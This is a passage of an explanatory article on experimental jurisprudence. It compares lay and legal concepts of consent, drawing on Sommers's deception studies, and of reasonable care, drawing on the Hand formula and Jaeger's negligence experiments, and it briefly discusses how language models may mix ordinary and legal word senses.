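# Ordinary and legal concepts of consent, reasonableness, intent and causation, and how language models compare with both

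## What is compared when ordinary and legal concepts are compared?

Experimental jurisprudence uses experiments, mostly surveys, to study concepts and questions of legal philosophy. Much of the work concerns words that lawyers share with everyone else, such as "consent", "reasonable", "intentional" and "cause". Lawyers and ordinary people can use the same word differently, as they do with "contract". On the standard legal view, a buyer and a seller have a binding contract as soon as one makes an offer and the other accepts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and David Hoffman (2015) found that ordinary people think the contract becomes binding later, when the transaction is complete.

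The comparison is between legal doctrine and the lay concept. Doctrine consists of the rules and definitions that courts, statutes and authoritative restatements (summaries of case law by bodies such as the American Law Institute) set out in a given jurisdiction. The lay concept is the pattern in how people without legal training apply a word, rather than the definition they would give. Most people can say whether a careless driver caused a crash, but far fewer could say what makes something a cause, and their definition might not fit their own judgments. Researchers therefore ask people to judge cases and infer the concept from the answers.

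### How ordinary words enter the law

Courts sometimes give a word its ordinary meaning. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 315. Interpretation* (2025), a standard instruction for civil juries, jurors should assume that the parties to a contract used words in their "usual and ordinary meaning" unless they intended a special one. American judges who call themselves textualists similarly read statutes for what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court applied a statute with mandatory penalties for anyone who "carries a firearm" during a drug crime. It held that the ordinary meaning of the phrase covers a gun in the locked glove compartment of a car.

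A ruling of this kind rests partly on a claim about how people talk, which a survey can support or undermine. Tobia's *Experimental Jurisprudence*, a 2022 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, describes one such survey by Klapper, Schmidt and Tarantola. They asked lay participants about a glove-compartment case, and 73% agreed that the mandatory penalty applied, as the Court had held, while 27% disagreed. But because the question was about the penalty, some participants may have answered according to what they thought the dealer deserved.

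Elsewhere, lawmakers keep the ordinary word but give it a technical definition. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American states' criminal codes, distinguishes four kinds of *mens rea*, the mental state that a crime requires: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the code, a person causes a result knowingly if he was "practically certain" that it would occur, and recklessly if he acted despite a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of causing it. Everyday English does not require speakers to draw the line between knowing and risk-taking at practical certainty. Once a legislature has drawn it there, however, a juror who relies on the everyday sense of "know" misapplies the law. A survey that finds a gap between the everyday and legal senses is not evidence of what "knowingly" means in the code, but it is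 evidence of how well jurors will apply the definition.

Tobia counts the word "reasonable" in over a third of modern published judicial decisions, yet juries often receive very little definition of it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024) defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care, and explains reasonable care by what a "reasonably careful person" would do in the same situation. Jurors must "decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the place of the plaintiff or defendant. The reasonably careful person is a version of the reasonable person, the imagined person against whose conduct or understanding the law measures a party's own. The instruction does not specify whether such a person does what most people do, does what would be ideal, or takes every precaution whose benefits outweigh its burdens. Legal philosophers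 have defended each of these answers. Jurors have to supply their own, and the most readily available guide is their everyday sense of "reasonable", so there is little legal doctrine for them to depart from.

A juror may meet several of these arrangements in a single trial. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 200. Duties of Judge and Jury* tells jurors in criminal cases that some words "have legal meanings that are different from their meanings in everyday use". The judge will define those words, so jurors have to set the lay concepts aside for them, but they are to give all other words their "ordinary, everyday meanings".

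Some legal terms have no ordinary counterpart. Tobia gives the example of the parol evidence rule, which limits the use of outside statements to change a written contract. He also points out that courts constantly presuppose some concepts they hardly ever name. For example, a contract binds someone only if he is the same person who agreed to it, but Tobia's search of American case law for "numerical identity", the philosophers' term for being one and the same thing, found only ten cases. He judges whether a concept is worth studying by whether the legally important idea has an ordinary counterpart, regardless of how often its name appears in statutes and rulings.

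### Vignette experiments

The usual method is the vignette experiment, in which people judge short stories that differ in one or a few controlled details. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman used it to study what makes an agreement seem binding. Participants read about a verbal agreement to buy a used car. In one version, the seller then had the car professionally cleaned and took down the "For Sale" sign. In the other, the seller did neither, because the car was already clean and stood indoors. On the standard view of contract formation, the two agreements are equally binding, since offer and acceptance are complete in both. But participants were more reluctant to cancel when the seller had cleaned the car and taken down the sign, which suggests that norms of reciprocity shape their sense of when a deal is binding.

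The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one version or the other, and the inference depends on this. People differ in age, politics, temperament and experience of buying cars. If students had read one version and pensioners the other, any difference in their answers might have come from differences between the two groups of people. Random assignment tends to balance such differences across the groups, and statistical tests estimate how large any remaining chance imbalance is likely to be. When the groups' answers differ by too much to attribute to chance, the best explanation is the detail that the researchers changed. The method can also detect influences that participants are unaware of, which neither direct questions nor a philosopher's introspection can reliably do. It does not establish that people in another country would respond in the same way, or explain why the detail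 mattered.

In another of Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's experiments, all participants imagined that they had signed a contract and had 72 hours to cancel it. One group was told that the contract took effect at once, and the other that it would take effect after the 72 hours unless they cancelled first. This small change of wording made the second group more open to shopping around for a better deal, although both groups could cancel on the same terms for the same period. Legal form therefore affected lay judgment, since participants gave weight to whether the contract was formally in force even where this made no difference to their freedom to leave it.

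All of these comparisons use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees one version of the story. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several versions and can compare them. The choice of design can change the result, as Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) showed with a story about a strawberry farm. For two years the owner puts up flood barriers to protect her workers' lodgings, but no flood comes. In the third year she spends part of the barrier money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low all season, and in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. The participants then estimated how likely a flood had been that year "from an objective point of view".

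Everything Ms Russel could have known is the same in both versions. When separate groups each read one ending, their probability estimates differed by a fairly large margin. When the same participants read both endings side by side, with different names for the farmers, their estimates did not differ significantly. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the ordinary concept of objective probability does not depend on the outcome, and that the difference between the separate groups is a performance error, a mistake in applying a concept that people otherwise grasp.

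That conclusion is plausible but does not follow from the numbers alone. A participant who sees both endings can easily spot what the researchers have changed, and may give matching answers to avoid looking inconsistent. The between-subjects design is also arguably more realistic, since a juror hears about one flood and never about the same case with a harmless ending. It measures how people judge a single case when they meet it, while the within-subjects design measures what they are willing to stand by once they have compared it with another. Which of these is the lay concept is a question of interpretation, and much of the disagreement about errors in lay judgment depends on the answer.

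### From the plain man to survey data

Legal philosophers appealed to ordinary concepts long before most of them considered running surveys. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré treated "the plain man's notions of causation" as relevant to the law. They held that ordinary causal thinking depends on two contrasts, one between normal and abnormal events and the other between free, intentional human actions and other events. Hart and Honoré offered no survey to support these claims about how people think.

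Later philosophers made similar appeals. In 1975 Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels who have public rules and institutions but need no sanctions, because none of them wishes to disobey. He held that everybody would recognise this as a legal system. When Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner (2023) put the case to lay participants, a majority of 59% shared Raz's intuition, but 35% rejected it.

F. C. Sharp and M. C. Otto published a survey of popular attitudes to retributive punishment in 1910, and in 1955 Arnold Rose and Arthur Prell tested whether people judge the seriousness of a crime by the social class of the criminal. The central early work of the modern kind is Paul Robinson and John Darley's *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), which compared lay intuitions with criminal law across many scenarios. One set of scenarios described forced intercourse and varied whether the two people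 were strangers, on a date or married. Participants judged whether the victim had consented and whether the victim had caused the outcome.

In the 1930s Frederick Beutel used the name "experimental jurisprudence" for a programme of scientifically testing how laws affect behaviour, which had little to do with legal concepts. Lawrence Solum used the phrase in its present sense in 2014, by analogy with experimental philosophy, which applies survey methods to philosophical questions. Since then researchers have extended the approach from criminal law to contracts, torts, property and the interpretation of statutes, and some have run the same study in several countries.

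### What the studies claim

Tobia counts survey data about a legal word as experimental jurisprudence only if the data also bear on a question of legal theory. The researchers who ran the firearm survey used the 73% figure to answer a legal question, whether the Supreme Court had decided *Muscarello* correctly. The survey would have met Tobia's definition if they had drawn a conclusion about what carrying is, or about the nature of ordinary meaning.

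Many of the studies address what Tobia calls the folk-law thesis, the claim that ordinary concepts are central to legal ones. In the strong version of the thesis, a legal concept is identical to its everyday counterpart, while in the weak version the two only share some features. The strong version is easy to refute for any word that has a technical definition. The weak version is enough to make the research worthwhile, because even a mismatch helps show what is distinctive about the legal concept.

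Neither version implies that the law should follow lay opinion, and most researchers in the field do not hold that it should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them treat a legal concept's agreement with the ordinary one as at best a reason in its favor that other reasons can outweigh. Roseanna Sommers found that most people think a patient consented to surgery even though his doctor had lied about the cost, but she argues against simply writing that view into law. Robinson and Darley do defend a closer match for criminal law. They argue that a criminal code at odds with the community's sense of justice loses moral credibility, which makes people less willing to obey it.

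If two thirds of a study's participants answer that someone consented, this is evidence about the ordinary concept of consent, but only indirect evidence about what a jury would decide after a trial. Participants read a vignette alone, and it is often only a paragraph long. Unlike jurors, they hear no witnesses or instructions from a judge, they do not deliberate, and they often do not know that the question is a legal one.

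### Why language models raise the question anew

With human participants, researchers know roughly which concept they are measuring, because they can recruit people who have never studied law. They cannot separate ordinary and legal concepts this way in a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text includes forum arguments, novels and news reports, where "consent" and "cause" have their everyday use. It also includes statutes, judicial opinions, contracts and textbooks, where the same words may carry a technical sense, usually without a label to mark the change. The collection can include published vignette studies too, so a model may reproduce a well-known human result because it was trained on the study itself.

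In a second stage of training, developers use answers that people have written or preferred, or that another model has graded against written guidelines. These people rely on their own understanding of the words, and the guidelines may favour caution, or disapproval of anyone who deceives. The finished model could therefore apply the lay concept, the legal doctrine, or a pattern that its developers encouraged and that matches neither. Which one it applies may also depend on the wording of the question, since a prompt that sounds like a law examination is more likely to produce an answer based on doctrine.

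One way to find out is to give the model vignettes, but its answers can agree with people's in two ways. In directional agreement, the model's answers shift the same way as people's when a detail of the story changes. In level agreement, they fall at the same point on the scale. Given the used-car story, a model might agree with people in direction, by being more reluctant to cancel on the seller who had the car cleaned. It might still agree with a contracts textbook in level, by treating both agreements as binding from the moment of acceptance.

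Some judges have begun to consult language models. In a 2024 concurring opinion, Judge Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit cited ChatGPT on a question of legal interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several scholars have criticized this practice. A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word wants to know how people outside the courts use it, but if the model learned the word largely from judicial opinions, its answer will reflect how earlier judges used it.

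## When do ordinary people say that someone consented?

At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexually assaulting Andrea Constand, the jury asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. The judge replied that he had already given them the definition of the crime, penetration "without the complainant's consent", and that they would have to decide what consent meant to them. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), cites this exchange as an example of how far courts rely on jurors' own idea of consent. Her experiments concern a different situation, in which one person agrees to something only because the other has lied.

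Lawyers and philosophers usually hold that such an agreement is not valid consent, a position Sommers calls the canonical view. On this view, consent matters because it expresses a person's autonomous choice, and a choice is autonomous only if the person makes it knowingly, competently and freely. A threat takes away freedom, severe dementia takes away competence, and a material lie, meaning one about something that matters to the person's decision, takes away knowledge. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* (Demaree-Cotton, 2020) also describes the idea that valid consent is autonomous consent as the received view in moral philosophy and bioethics.

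The bioethicists Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum apply the view to a woman called Riya, who makes it clear to Owen that she finds cheating unacceptable. Owen has a partner but tells Riya he is single, and they sleep together. Bromwich and Millum argue that Riya did not consent to what happened, because she waived her right against sex only with an unattached Owen.

Some scholars disagree. The legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer is willing to say that a woman validly consents to sex with a man who has hidden his marriage from her, though he wrongs her in some other way. The "Revisionary View" in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* holds more broadly that neither false beliefs nor ignorance makes a person's decisions less autonomous. These are minority positions, and Sommers wrote her stories so that they contain no consent under nearly every academic theory.

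### Agreement obtained by a lie

Sommers recruited American adults online and gave them short stories. In each story, one person will agree to something only on a certain condition. Another person, who knows this, lies that the condition is met, and the first person agrees. In the medical story, Marvin is considering elective surgery for ankle pain but would refuse it if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that his insurance will not cover the operation but tells him that it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery.

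Participants rated to what extent Marvin had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Of the 97 who read the story, 66% chose a number above the midpoint, and 35% chose 100. Sommers found similar results with lies about sex, a police search, a scientific study and the sale of a house.

| What the person agreed to | The lie | Participants | Mean consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | The man is unmarried | 100 | 77 |
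| Ankle surgery | Insurance will cover it | 97 | 67 |
| Police search of a flat | The officers want only drugs, not guns | 58 | 82 |
| Brain scan for research | The study is about Alzheimer's disease | 51 | 73 |
| Buying a house | The house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| Sex, after which the woman contracts HIV | The man does not have HIV | 52 | 49 |

Most people answered near one end of the scale or the other, so the averages don't show how divided they were. In the story about the married man, 32% gave the maximum rating and 12% gave a rating below 50. In the HIV story, participants split roughly in half. Across all her studies, Sommers reports that between one eighth and one half of participants said there was no consent, so most people share the lay concept of consent but a substantial minority does not.

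Many of these groups were small, and most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Sommers therefore gave the first five stories in the table to a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most of them again saw consent in each story, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the stories.

Participants did not excuse the liars. On average, they rated the married man 13 out of 100 for likeability and 85 for wrongness. Attitudes to women's sexual conduct cannot fully explain the pattern either, since it also appears in scenarios about houses and ankles, and swapping the sexes of the two characters made no significant difference.

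Sommers also varied the outcome. Consent ratings were about the same whether or not the woman contracted HIV, and whether the police found child pornography or a bootleg recording of a musical on a suspect's laptop. But each of these groups had only about 50 people, so Sommers could have missed a modest effect of the outcome.

### Does "consent" mean more than saying yes?

The legal theorist Peter Westen separates factual consent, which is going along with something, from legal consent, which makes the other person's conduct permissible. Someone who says yes at gunpoint consents only in the factual sense. If Sommers's participants were using the word in that sense, they would not be disagreeing with the canonical view, since Marvin did say yes.

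Sommers gave each of 101 participants one of two versions of a story about Sophia, who is about to have surgery on her left ankle. Her surgeon offers to correct a bunion on her right foot during the same operation, and she wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, he tells her truthfully that it will not, she refuses, and he corrects the bunion anyway. In the other, he falsely tells her that it will, she agrees, and he corrects the bunion.

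The average consent rating was 8 when Sophia had refused and 42 when she had agreed because of the lie. Participants also thought that the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for "performing an operation on Sophia against her wishes" than the surgeon who operated despite her refusal (5.0 against 6.2 on a seven-point scale). They therefore gave her agreement some moral weight, even though the surgeon had obtained it by deceit.

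But a rating of 42 is below the midpoint of the scale and well below Marvin's 67, although both doctors lied about insurance cover. Sommers then told participants that battery means intentionally touching someone without their authorization, and asked them to vote as jurors. Sixty percent voted that the lying surgeon had committed battery, not significantly different from the 69% who voted that the surgeon who ignored a refusal had done so. So ratings of consent are an imperfect guide to how people would vote after a judge had defined battery for them.

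In one study, participants saw much less consent when a woman was threatened than when she was deceived. In one story, Ann refuses to sleep with married men, and Kevin, who is married, tells her he is single. In another, Kevin threatens to spread an embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Ann sleeps with him in both stories. Participants in a pilot study had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong, but the 111 participants in the main study gave an average consent rating of 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. In another experiment, with 151 people, participants also saw less consent when Kevin had bought Ann drinks until she could hardly stand.

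So participants took "consent" to mean more than saying yes, but the wording of the question still affected their answers. When Sommers asked whether Ann had acted "of her own free will", the averages were 84 for the lie and 30 for the threat. When Sommers asked whether Ann had given Kevin permission, they were 82 and 57. Many participants apparently thought that a person could give permission without doing so freely.

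### Freedom to refuse a search

In their written comments, participants often said that when Ann was deceived, she could have refused or found out more about Kevin first, but when she was blackmailed, she had no real choice. If people judge consent by whether someone had a real chance to say no, their judgment depends on how much pressure they think the person was under.

This matters for police searches, because American police may search a person or a home without a warrant or any particular grounds if the person agrees, and they do not have to say that the person can refuse. Vanessa Bohns, a social psychologist, notes in Behavioral Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent* that over 90% of police searches are of this kind, and that the rate of agreement can exceed 99%. She and Sommers tested a request of this kind experimentally and found that the people who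 received it did not feel free to refuse.

Sommers and Bohns worry that people who judge such an encounter from outside can underestimate the pressure. A juror who does so may share the suspect's concept of consent and still reach the wrong answer, because she misjudges what the suspect experienced. The same mistake could have raised the rating of 82 in Sommers's table for the search in which a man opens his door to two police officers. The story mentions only the officers' lie about what they were looking for, so participants had to imagine how easily he could have sent them away.

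### Which lies defeat consent?

Most people do think that some lies invalidate consent. Sommers gave each of 152 participants one of three stories about a woman who agrees to sex with a man who has deceived her. In one, the man is her boyfriend's identical twin, who gets into her bed and pretends to be her boyfriend. In the others, the man has lied about having HIV or about being married. The average consent ratings were 26 for the twin, 46 for HIV and 79 for marriage. Most participants called the twin's conduct rape, but hardly any said this of the married man's.

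These results count against two explanations of why lies so often seem compatible with consent. One is that people consider only whether the person wanted to go ahead at the time. Given what she believed, Alexandra wanted to have sex when the twin asked her, but most participants still denied that she had consented. The other is that people blame victims for being gullible. Participants did write that Marvin should have rung his insurance company. But the twin's lie did more to defeat consent than a lie about confidential medical records, even though the medical lie is much harder to catch and Alexandra could have exposed the twin with a little conversation.

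Sommers considered two other explanations. One is that a lie defeats consent when it concerns something that matters greatly to the person deceived. The other is that the lie must be essential, meaning that it is about the nature of the thing or act agreed to. The twin's lie fits both explanations, since most people care a great deal about whom they are sleeping with, and the partner's identity is arguably part of the act. To distinguish between them, Sommers needed essential lies that the deceived person would hardly mind.

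In one of her stories, a man called Steve is collecting loyalty points for a free trip to Europe. He buys a $50 toy to give to charity, but cares mostly about whether the purchase earns points. In one version, the salesperson lies about the points. In the other, the salesperson tells him he is buying a bicycle, but a camera arrives. The other two stories have the same design. A volunteer who wants to help medical students learns that the students already knew the material, or that the professor is examining his ears instead of his abdomen. A woman gets a tattoo in a place that her clients find offensive, or gets the Chinese word for "wisdom" instead of the Japanese one the tattooist promised.

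The 604 participants, about 100 for each version of each story, judged that the material lies mattered more to the person deceived. But they rated consent lower after the essential lies, and this difference did not vary significantly between the three stories. The type of lie accounted for about 12% of the variation in consent ratings, after allowing for differences between the stories. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) later adapted published experiments on consent and contracts for language models.

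This evidence suggests that most people judge consent by whether what happened is what the person agreed to, rather than by which facts the person cared about most. But the experiment depends on how Sommers classified the lies. It seems natural to say that Steve agreed to buy a bicycle and that the points were an extra. But one could also say that he agreed to a purchase that earned points, in which case the lie about points would be essential. Critics of the corresponding legal distinction have long objected that the answer depends on how one describes the act.

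Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two independent tests of what is essential, both used by linguists and cognitive scientists to study how people mentally divide up actions. As their names suggest, the "by" test depends on whether people would describe someone as doing one thing by doing another, and the "basically doing" test on what they say the person is basically doing. The "by" test predicted people's judgments of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. This supports the idea that consent judgments depend on how people represent the act, but the answer varies with the measure a researcher chooses.

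### Being able to choose and choosing well

Lay people may value autonomy differently from philosophers. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) distinguishes between having the capacity to make an autonomous decision and using it. A drunk person may temporarily lack the capacity, while a sober person who agrees on a foolish impulse has it but doesn't use it.

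In Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, participants read stories about sex, medicine and police entry. They were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity to decide autonomously, but not when the person had that capacity and failed to use it. In the second experiment, this held even when the decision was irrational. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that people tie valid consent to having the capacity. Whether someone actually decides autonomously seems to affect how wrong people think it is for the other person to go ahead.

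This helps explain why people can accept Marvin's consent as valid and still think very badly of the doctor who lied to him. Marvin is sober, rational and able to decide, and the lie deprives him of a fact without making him less capable. On the canonical view, his consent is invalid because his capacity to decide is of little use to him without accurate information.

Capacity cannot explain why people say there was no consent in the twin's case, since Alexandra is as capable as Marvin. A better explanation is that she never agreed to sex with that man. But that cannot explain the cases where Ann is drunk or blackmailed, because she knew who Kevin was and what he wanted. The two accounts are best understood as parts of the same concept. Most people seem to require that the person agreed to the specific act, had the capacity to decide, and had a real chance to refuse. They do not generally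 require that the person knew everything that mattered to them.

### Promises and fine print

People who are deceived into signing a contract could often have found the truth in its fine print, which contradicts what the seller told them. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) ran four studies on such fraud, which Sommers summarizes in *Commonsense Consent*. Their results suggest that people who sign a contract because they were deceived think they have consented to its terms and are bound by them. This belief discourages them from pursuing claims they could win.

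A lawyer would be more hopeful about such a claim. In American law, a deceived party can cancel a contract if she agreed to it in reasonable reliance on the other side's fraudulent statement. The parol evidence rule, which limits the use of statements made outside the written contract, does not necessarily protect the seller. In 1927, for example, the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed outside evidence that fraudulent statements had induced a contract, even though the contract had a clause denying reliance on such statements. Fine print can still weaken a claim, because the seller may argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a promise that the written contract contradicts.

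Whether the deceived person consented, whether the terms are fair and whether a court would enforce them are separate questions. The house buyers in the termite story can cancel their purchase because of the seller's fraud, but the contract remains in force until they do. A participant who says the buyers consented may therefore be right about the law, but would be wrong to infer that the buyers have to keep the house. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers think this inference keeps victims from complaining.

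One of Sommers's participants described this experience. A doctor had lied to him about whether his insurance would cover a procedure. He thought he might have grounds for a lawsuit, but felt that he had still consented of his own free will and should have checked with the insurer.

### Where does the law differ from the lay concept?

The law makes a distinction similar to the one between essential and material lies. Fraud in the factum is deception about the act itself, and fraud in the inducement is deception about a reason for agreeing to it. Where courts apply the distinction, only fraud in the factum invalidates consent. In 1884 an Irish court heard the case of a man who had sex with a woman by pretending to be her husband, and reasoned that the man's identity was part of the essence of the act. Most of Sommers's participants took the same view of the twin. The legal distinction roughly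 matches how ordinary people judge consent, though scholars have called it arbitrary.

The resemblance is closest in the law on sex. In most American states, it is not rape to obtain sex by deception. A 2007 survey of state laws counted only seven that criminalized every form of it, though several other states criminalize it when the deceiver impersonates someone. McJunkin, in *Deconstructing Rape by Fraud*, finds the doctrine of rape by fraud extremely narrow and in tension with the idea that rape law protects sexual autonomy. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong even when the lie is an everyday one, such as a lie about one's attitude to pets. The typical participant in Sommers's studies shares the leniency that both papers criticize.

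In a few sexual cases, ordinary people are stricter than the law about what counts as consent. Participants saw little consent when Kevin blackmailed Ann into sex by threatening to reveal a secret, but most American jurisdictions would not treat this as rape. The law is often stricter about HIV. Many jurisdictions treat even a failure to disclose a communicable disease as defeating consent, while participants were evenly divided on whether someone who was lied to about HIV had consented.

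Courts disagree about whether consent to a search is valid when police obtain it by deception. In 2017, a federal appeals court accepted a suspect's consent even though officers investigating him for credit-card fraud had pretended to be following up on a burglary he had reported. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, holds that consent is ineffective if an officer obtained it by misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit allows undercover officers to pose as civilians but does not allow officers who identify themselves as police to lie about why they want to come in. Whether the lay view of the search in Sommers's table differs from the law therefore depends on which circuit the flat is in.

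Trespass and kidnapping decisions are no more consistent. Federal appeals courts have refused to find trespass where reporters entered a clinic by posing as patients, or got supermarket jobs with false résumés. In 1888, a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he intended her for a brothel. Two years later, another man tricked someone into sailing to Mexico by promising railway work at $35 a month, when the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called it "a shabby trick, but not a crime". The distinction between essential and material lies would separate the two decisions, since the first man lied about what the work was and the second about what it paid, but Sommers presents them as contradictory.

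The lay concept of consent departs more clearly from the law on contracts and research. A house sale is voidable if the seller lied about termites, even though the buyers knew which house they were buying. Researchers in the United States normally have to tell participants the purpose of a study, and federal rules require them to get a waiver from a review board before deceiving participants. But most of Sommers's participants thought that a woman had consented to a brain scan even though a researcher had deceived her about its purpose.

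In medicine, the departure is probable but less certain. Judges and textbook writers often state that a patient's consent is invalid if a doctor obtained it by fraud. However, one of the leading decisions that Sommers cites requires doctors to disclose the hazards of a treatment, and another concerns when an operation counts as battery because the patient did not agree to that procedure. Neither is about a lie like the one in Marvin's case, where the doctor performed the operation that Marvin had agreed to but lied about who would pay.

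Sommers suggests that judges who depart from the canonical view may share the public's intuitions, or may be reluctant to stray too far from them. Her surveys are consistent with this but included no judges. Centuries of rape law may also have shaped what ordinary people count as consent to sex, though that would not easily explain why they judge house sales and surgery the same way.

### Should the law adopt the lay concept?

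Sommers thinks that the law should not simply adopt the lay concept of consent. Her main objection is that it gives every activity a fixed set of essential features, regardless of what the person cares about. The volunteer in the medical class had a strong reason to want the students to learn something and little reason to mind which part of his body the professor examined. Yet participants who read that the professor examined his ears instead of his abdomen saw less consent, on average, than those who read that the students already knew the material. Sommers argues that the point of consent is to let people decide for themselves what is worth doing and on what conditions, and that a standard that ignores what they care about cannot do this.

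She adds that public opinion can be wrong, and that surveys cannot settle what consent should require. The answer may differ between a police search, an advertisement and a sexual assault, because the rules for each have different purposes.

Lawmakers still need to know what jurors and citizens are likely to assume about consent. At the time of Sommers's article, the criminal codes of 21 states did not define consent, and eight of those states punished sexual penetration "without consent". If a legislature wants lies to invalidate consent, she recommends that statutes and jury instructions mention them explicitly. For example, Iowa's kidnapping statute requires only that the victim did not consent to being moved. A defendant who had tricked a truck driver into taking him to a remote spot argued, unsuccessfully, that the driver had consented. Iowa's false-imprisonment statute leaves less room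 for this argument because it covers confinement by "force, threat, or deception".

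## What do ordinary people count as reasonable?

Courts mostly leave jurors to decide what "reasonable" means, as they do with "consent". The word matters most in negligence cases, where an injured person sues someone whose carelessness allegedly led to the injury. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so courts require only reasonable care, not every possible precaution.

Many lawyers trace the reasonable person standard to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire burned down his neighbour's cottages. Menlove argued that he had done his best, but the court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". The standard is objective in that a jury compares the defendant with a generic person rather than someone of his own limited abilities.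 Legal scholars still disagree about how to work out what the generic person would do.

### Theories of reasonable care

One view is that a reasonable person does what most people do. Lawyers often attribute this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote of "a certain average of conduct". *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) explains it with an example from the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, in which a pedestrian on a crowded sidewalk slips on a banana peel that she failed to notice. If 25% of pedestrians would have seen and avoided the peel, most would have slipped as she did, so on this view she was not negligent.

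The problem with the average view is that it excuses carelessness in situations where most people are careless. Jaeger describes a stricter version, in which a reasonable person is as careful as the most careful members of the community, roughly those at the 90th percentile. The pedestrian would then be negligent, because the most attentive people would have seen the peel. This "aspirational" standard still depends on how people actually behave, since it never requires something that nobody would do.

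Economists ask instead whether a precaution was worth its cost. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the resulting loss.

Suppose a company carries chemicals in ordinary trucks, with a 5% chance of an accident that would do $1 million of damage. Trucks with reinforced sides would prevent the damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000. The company is negligent not to buy the reinforced trucks if they cost an extra $25,000, but not if they cost an extra $75,000, because that is more than the expected loss. Neither answer depends on what other companies do.

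Kantian scholars reject this arithmetic because it allows a company to endanger strangers whenever safety is expensive enough. They start from the idea that all people are free and equal, and hold that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent. On the strictest Kantian views, the burden of the precaution is irrelevant, so a company that skips a $75,000 precaution has no better excuse than one that skips a $25,000 precaution. Other scholars judge conduct by the virtues of a good person or by consideration for others. The feminist legal scholar Leslie Bender argued that tort law should focus on safety and help for the injured rather than on reasonableness and efficiency.

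Some recent theories, such as Benjamin Zipursky's, hold that a judgment of reasonableness is partly about how people behave and partly about how they should.

American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews, but tug owners did not yet generally supply them. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the owners liable. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

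The Hand formula has an uncertain place in the law. The most recent restatement lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in judging reasonable care. But Zipursky points out that none of the fifty states defines negligence by the formula, and jurors almost never hear of it.

In Britain, the traditional name for the reasonable person is "the man on the Clapham omnibus". Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in 2014 that it would be misconceived to call actual passengers to testify about what they would have done. On his view, a survey of lay people cannot establish what is reasonable. Such a survey can still help to show how jurors will apply the word.

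### Does common practice matter more than cost?

Jaeger tested whether lay people judge negligence by common practice or by cost. In his first experiment, 99 American adults acted as jurors in four short cases. They read Delaware's standard jury instruction on negligence and had to answer a question about it correctly to continue. In each case, a company decided against a precaution that would have prevented an injury. In one, the company bought ordinary trucks to haul chemicals, and a man suffered burns in an accident that trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented.

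Jaeger varied two details independently in a 2×2 design. Participants read that either 90% or 10% of those in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and that it cost either half or one and a half times the expected loss. The reinforced trucks, for example, cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000 and would have saved an expected $50,000. Each participant saw all four combinations, one in each case, with the combinations randomly assigned to cases. Arbel later gave a version of the study to language models.

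Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into what he calls a 21-point scale, on which 0 means complete confidence that the company was not negligent and 21 means complete confidence that it was.

| What participants read | Mean score, first experiment (99 people) | Mean score, second experiment (111 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% would have taken the precaution | 15.25 | 15.13 |
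| 10% would have taken the precaution | 10.27 | 12.10 |
| Precaution cost less than the expected loss | 13.31 | 13.53 |
| Precaution cost more than the expected loss | 12.20 | 13.70 |

In the first experiment, common practice changed the score by about five points. When 90% would have taken the precaution, 77% of verdicts went against the company, compared with 49% when only 10% would have. Cost changed the score by about 1.1 points in the direction the Hand formula implies, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

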